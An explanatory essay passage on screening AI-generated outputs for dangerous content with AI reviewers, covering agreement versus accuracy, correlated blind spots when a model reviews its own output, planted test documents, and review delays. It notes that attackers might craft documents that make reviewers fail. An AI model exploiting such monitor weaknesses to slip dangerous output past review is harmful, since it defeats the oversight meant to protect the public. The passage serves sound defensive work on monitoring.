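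The AI reviewer looks by far the best, but this result depends on the invented error rates and on the assumption that specialists judge flagged outputs as well as any others. Specialists may become less careful when only 18 of the 518 outputs they review are dangerous.

Studies of AI reviewers measure agreement more often than accuracy. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) used five AI models to classify 3,133 requests by whether they called for working code or only for security knowledge. The models agreed closely, scoring 0.876 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. That score excludes 645 requests, about a fifth of the total, for which at least one model failed to give a usable answer. A laboratory would have to send such cases to a person or hold them back, since an attacker might learn to write documents that make the reviewer fail in this way.

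AI reviewers, like human ones, do worse on broad questions. In a small test with 26 answers, *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed most on the most concrete criterion and least on the most holistic one. GPT-4.1 was similarly inconsistent when Sharma and colleagues had it score biology papers.

Adding more AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If five models each miss a tenth of the dangerous outputs for unrelated reasons, all five will miss only one dangerous output in 100,000. If they share a blind spot, the other four may catch nothing that the first missed. This is a particular worry when a model reviews its own output, because the same training may lead it to classify a dangerous step as routine both times.

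A laboratory can measure some of these errors by planting test documents. If it adds 100 outputs that specialists already consider dangerous and the AI reviewer flags 90, the laboratory can estimate that the reviewer catches about 90% of such outputs. Randomly checking the outputs the AI approved would take far longer, because only two of the 49,482 in the example would be dangerous. The laboratory could also test its specialists with the planted documents. But these documents can contain only dangers that somebody has already thought of, so the laboratory would learn little about how well its reviewers catch new ones.

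Laboratories can also hold each output until someone has reviewed it, however fast their models work. This also delays useful work. A laboratory can shorten the review queue by generating fewer hazardous outputs or by deleting outputs that nobody needs.

Pre-release review cannot stop people elsewhere from generating something dangerous with their own models and posting it without review. Anyone who wants to act on a biological design must still obtain DNA and equipment, and there are far fewer suppliers to monitor than documents to read. Software exploits need no such materials, so the main protection against them is to fix the flaw before someone uses it.
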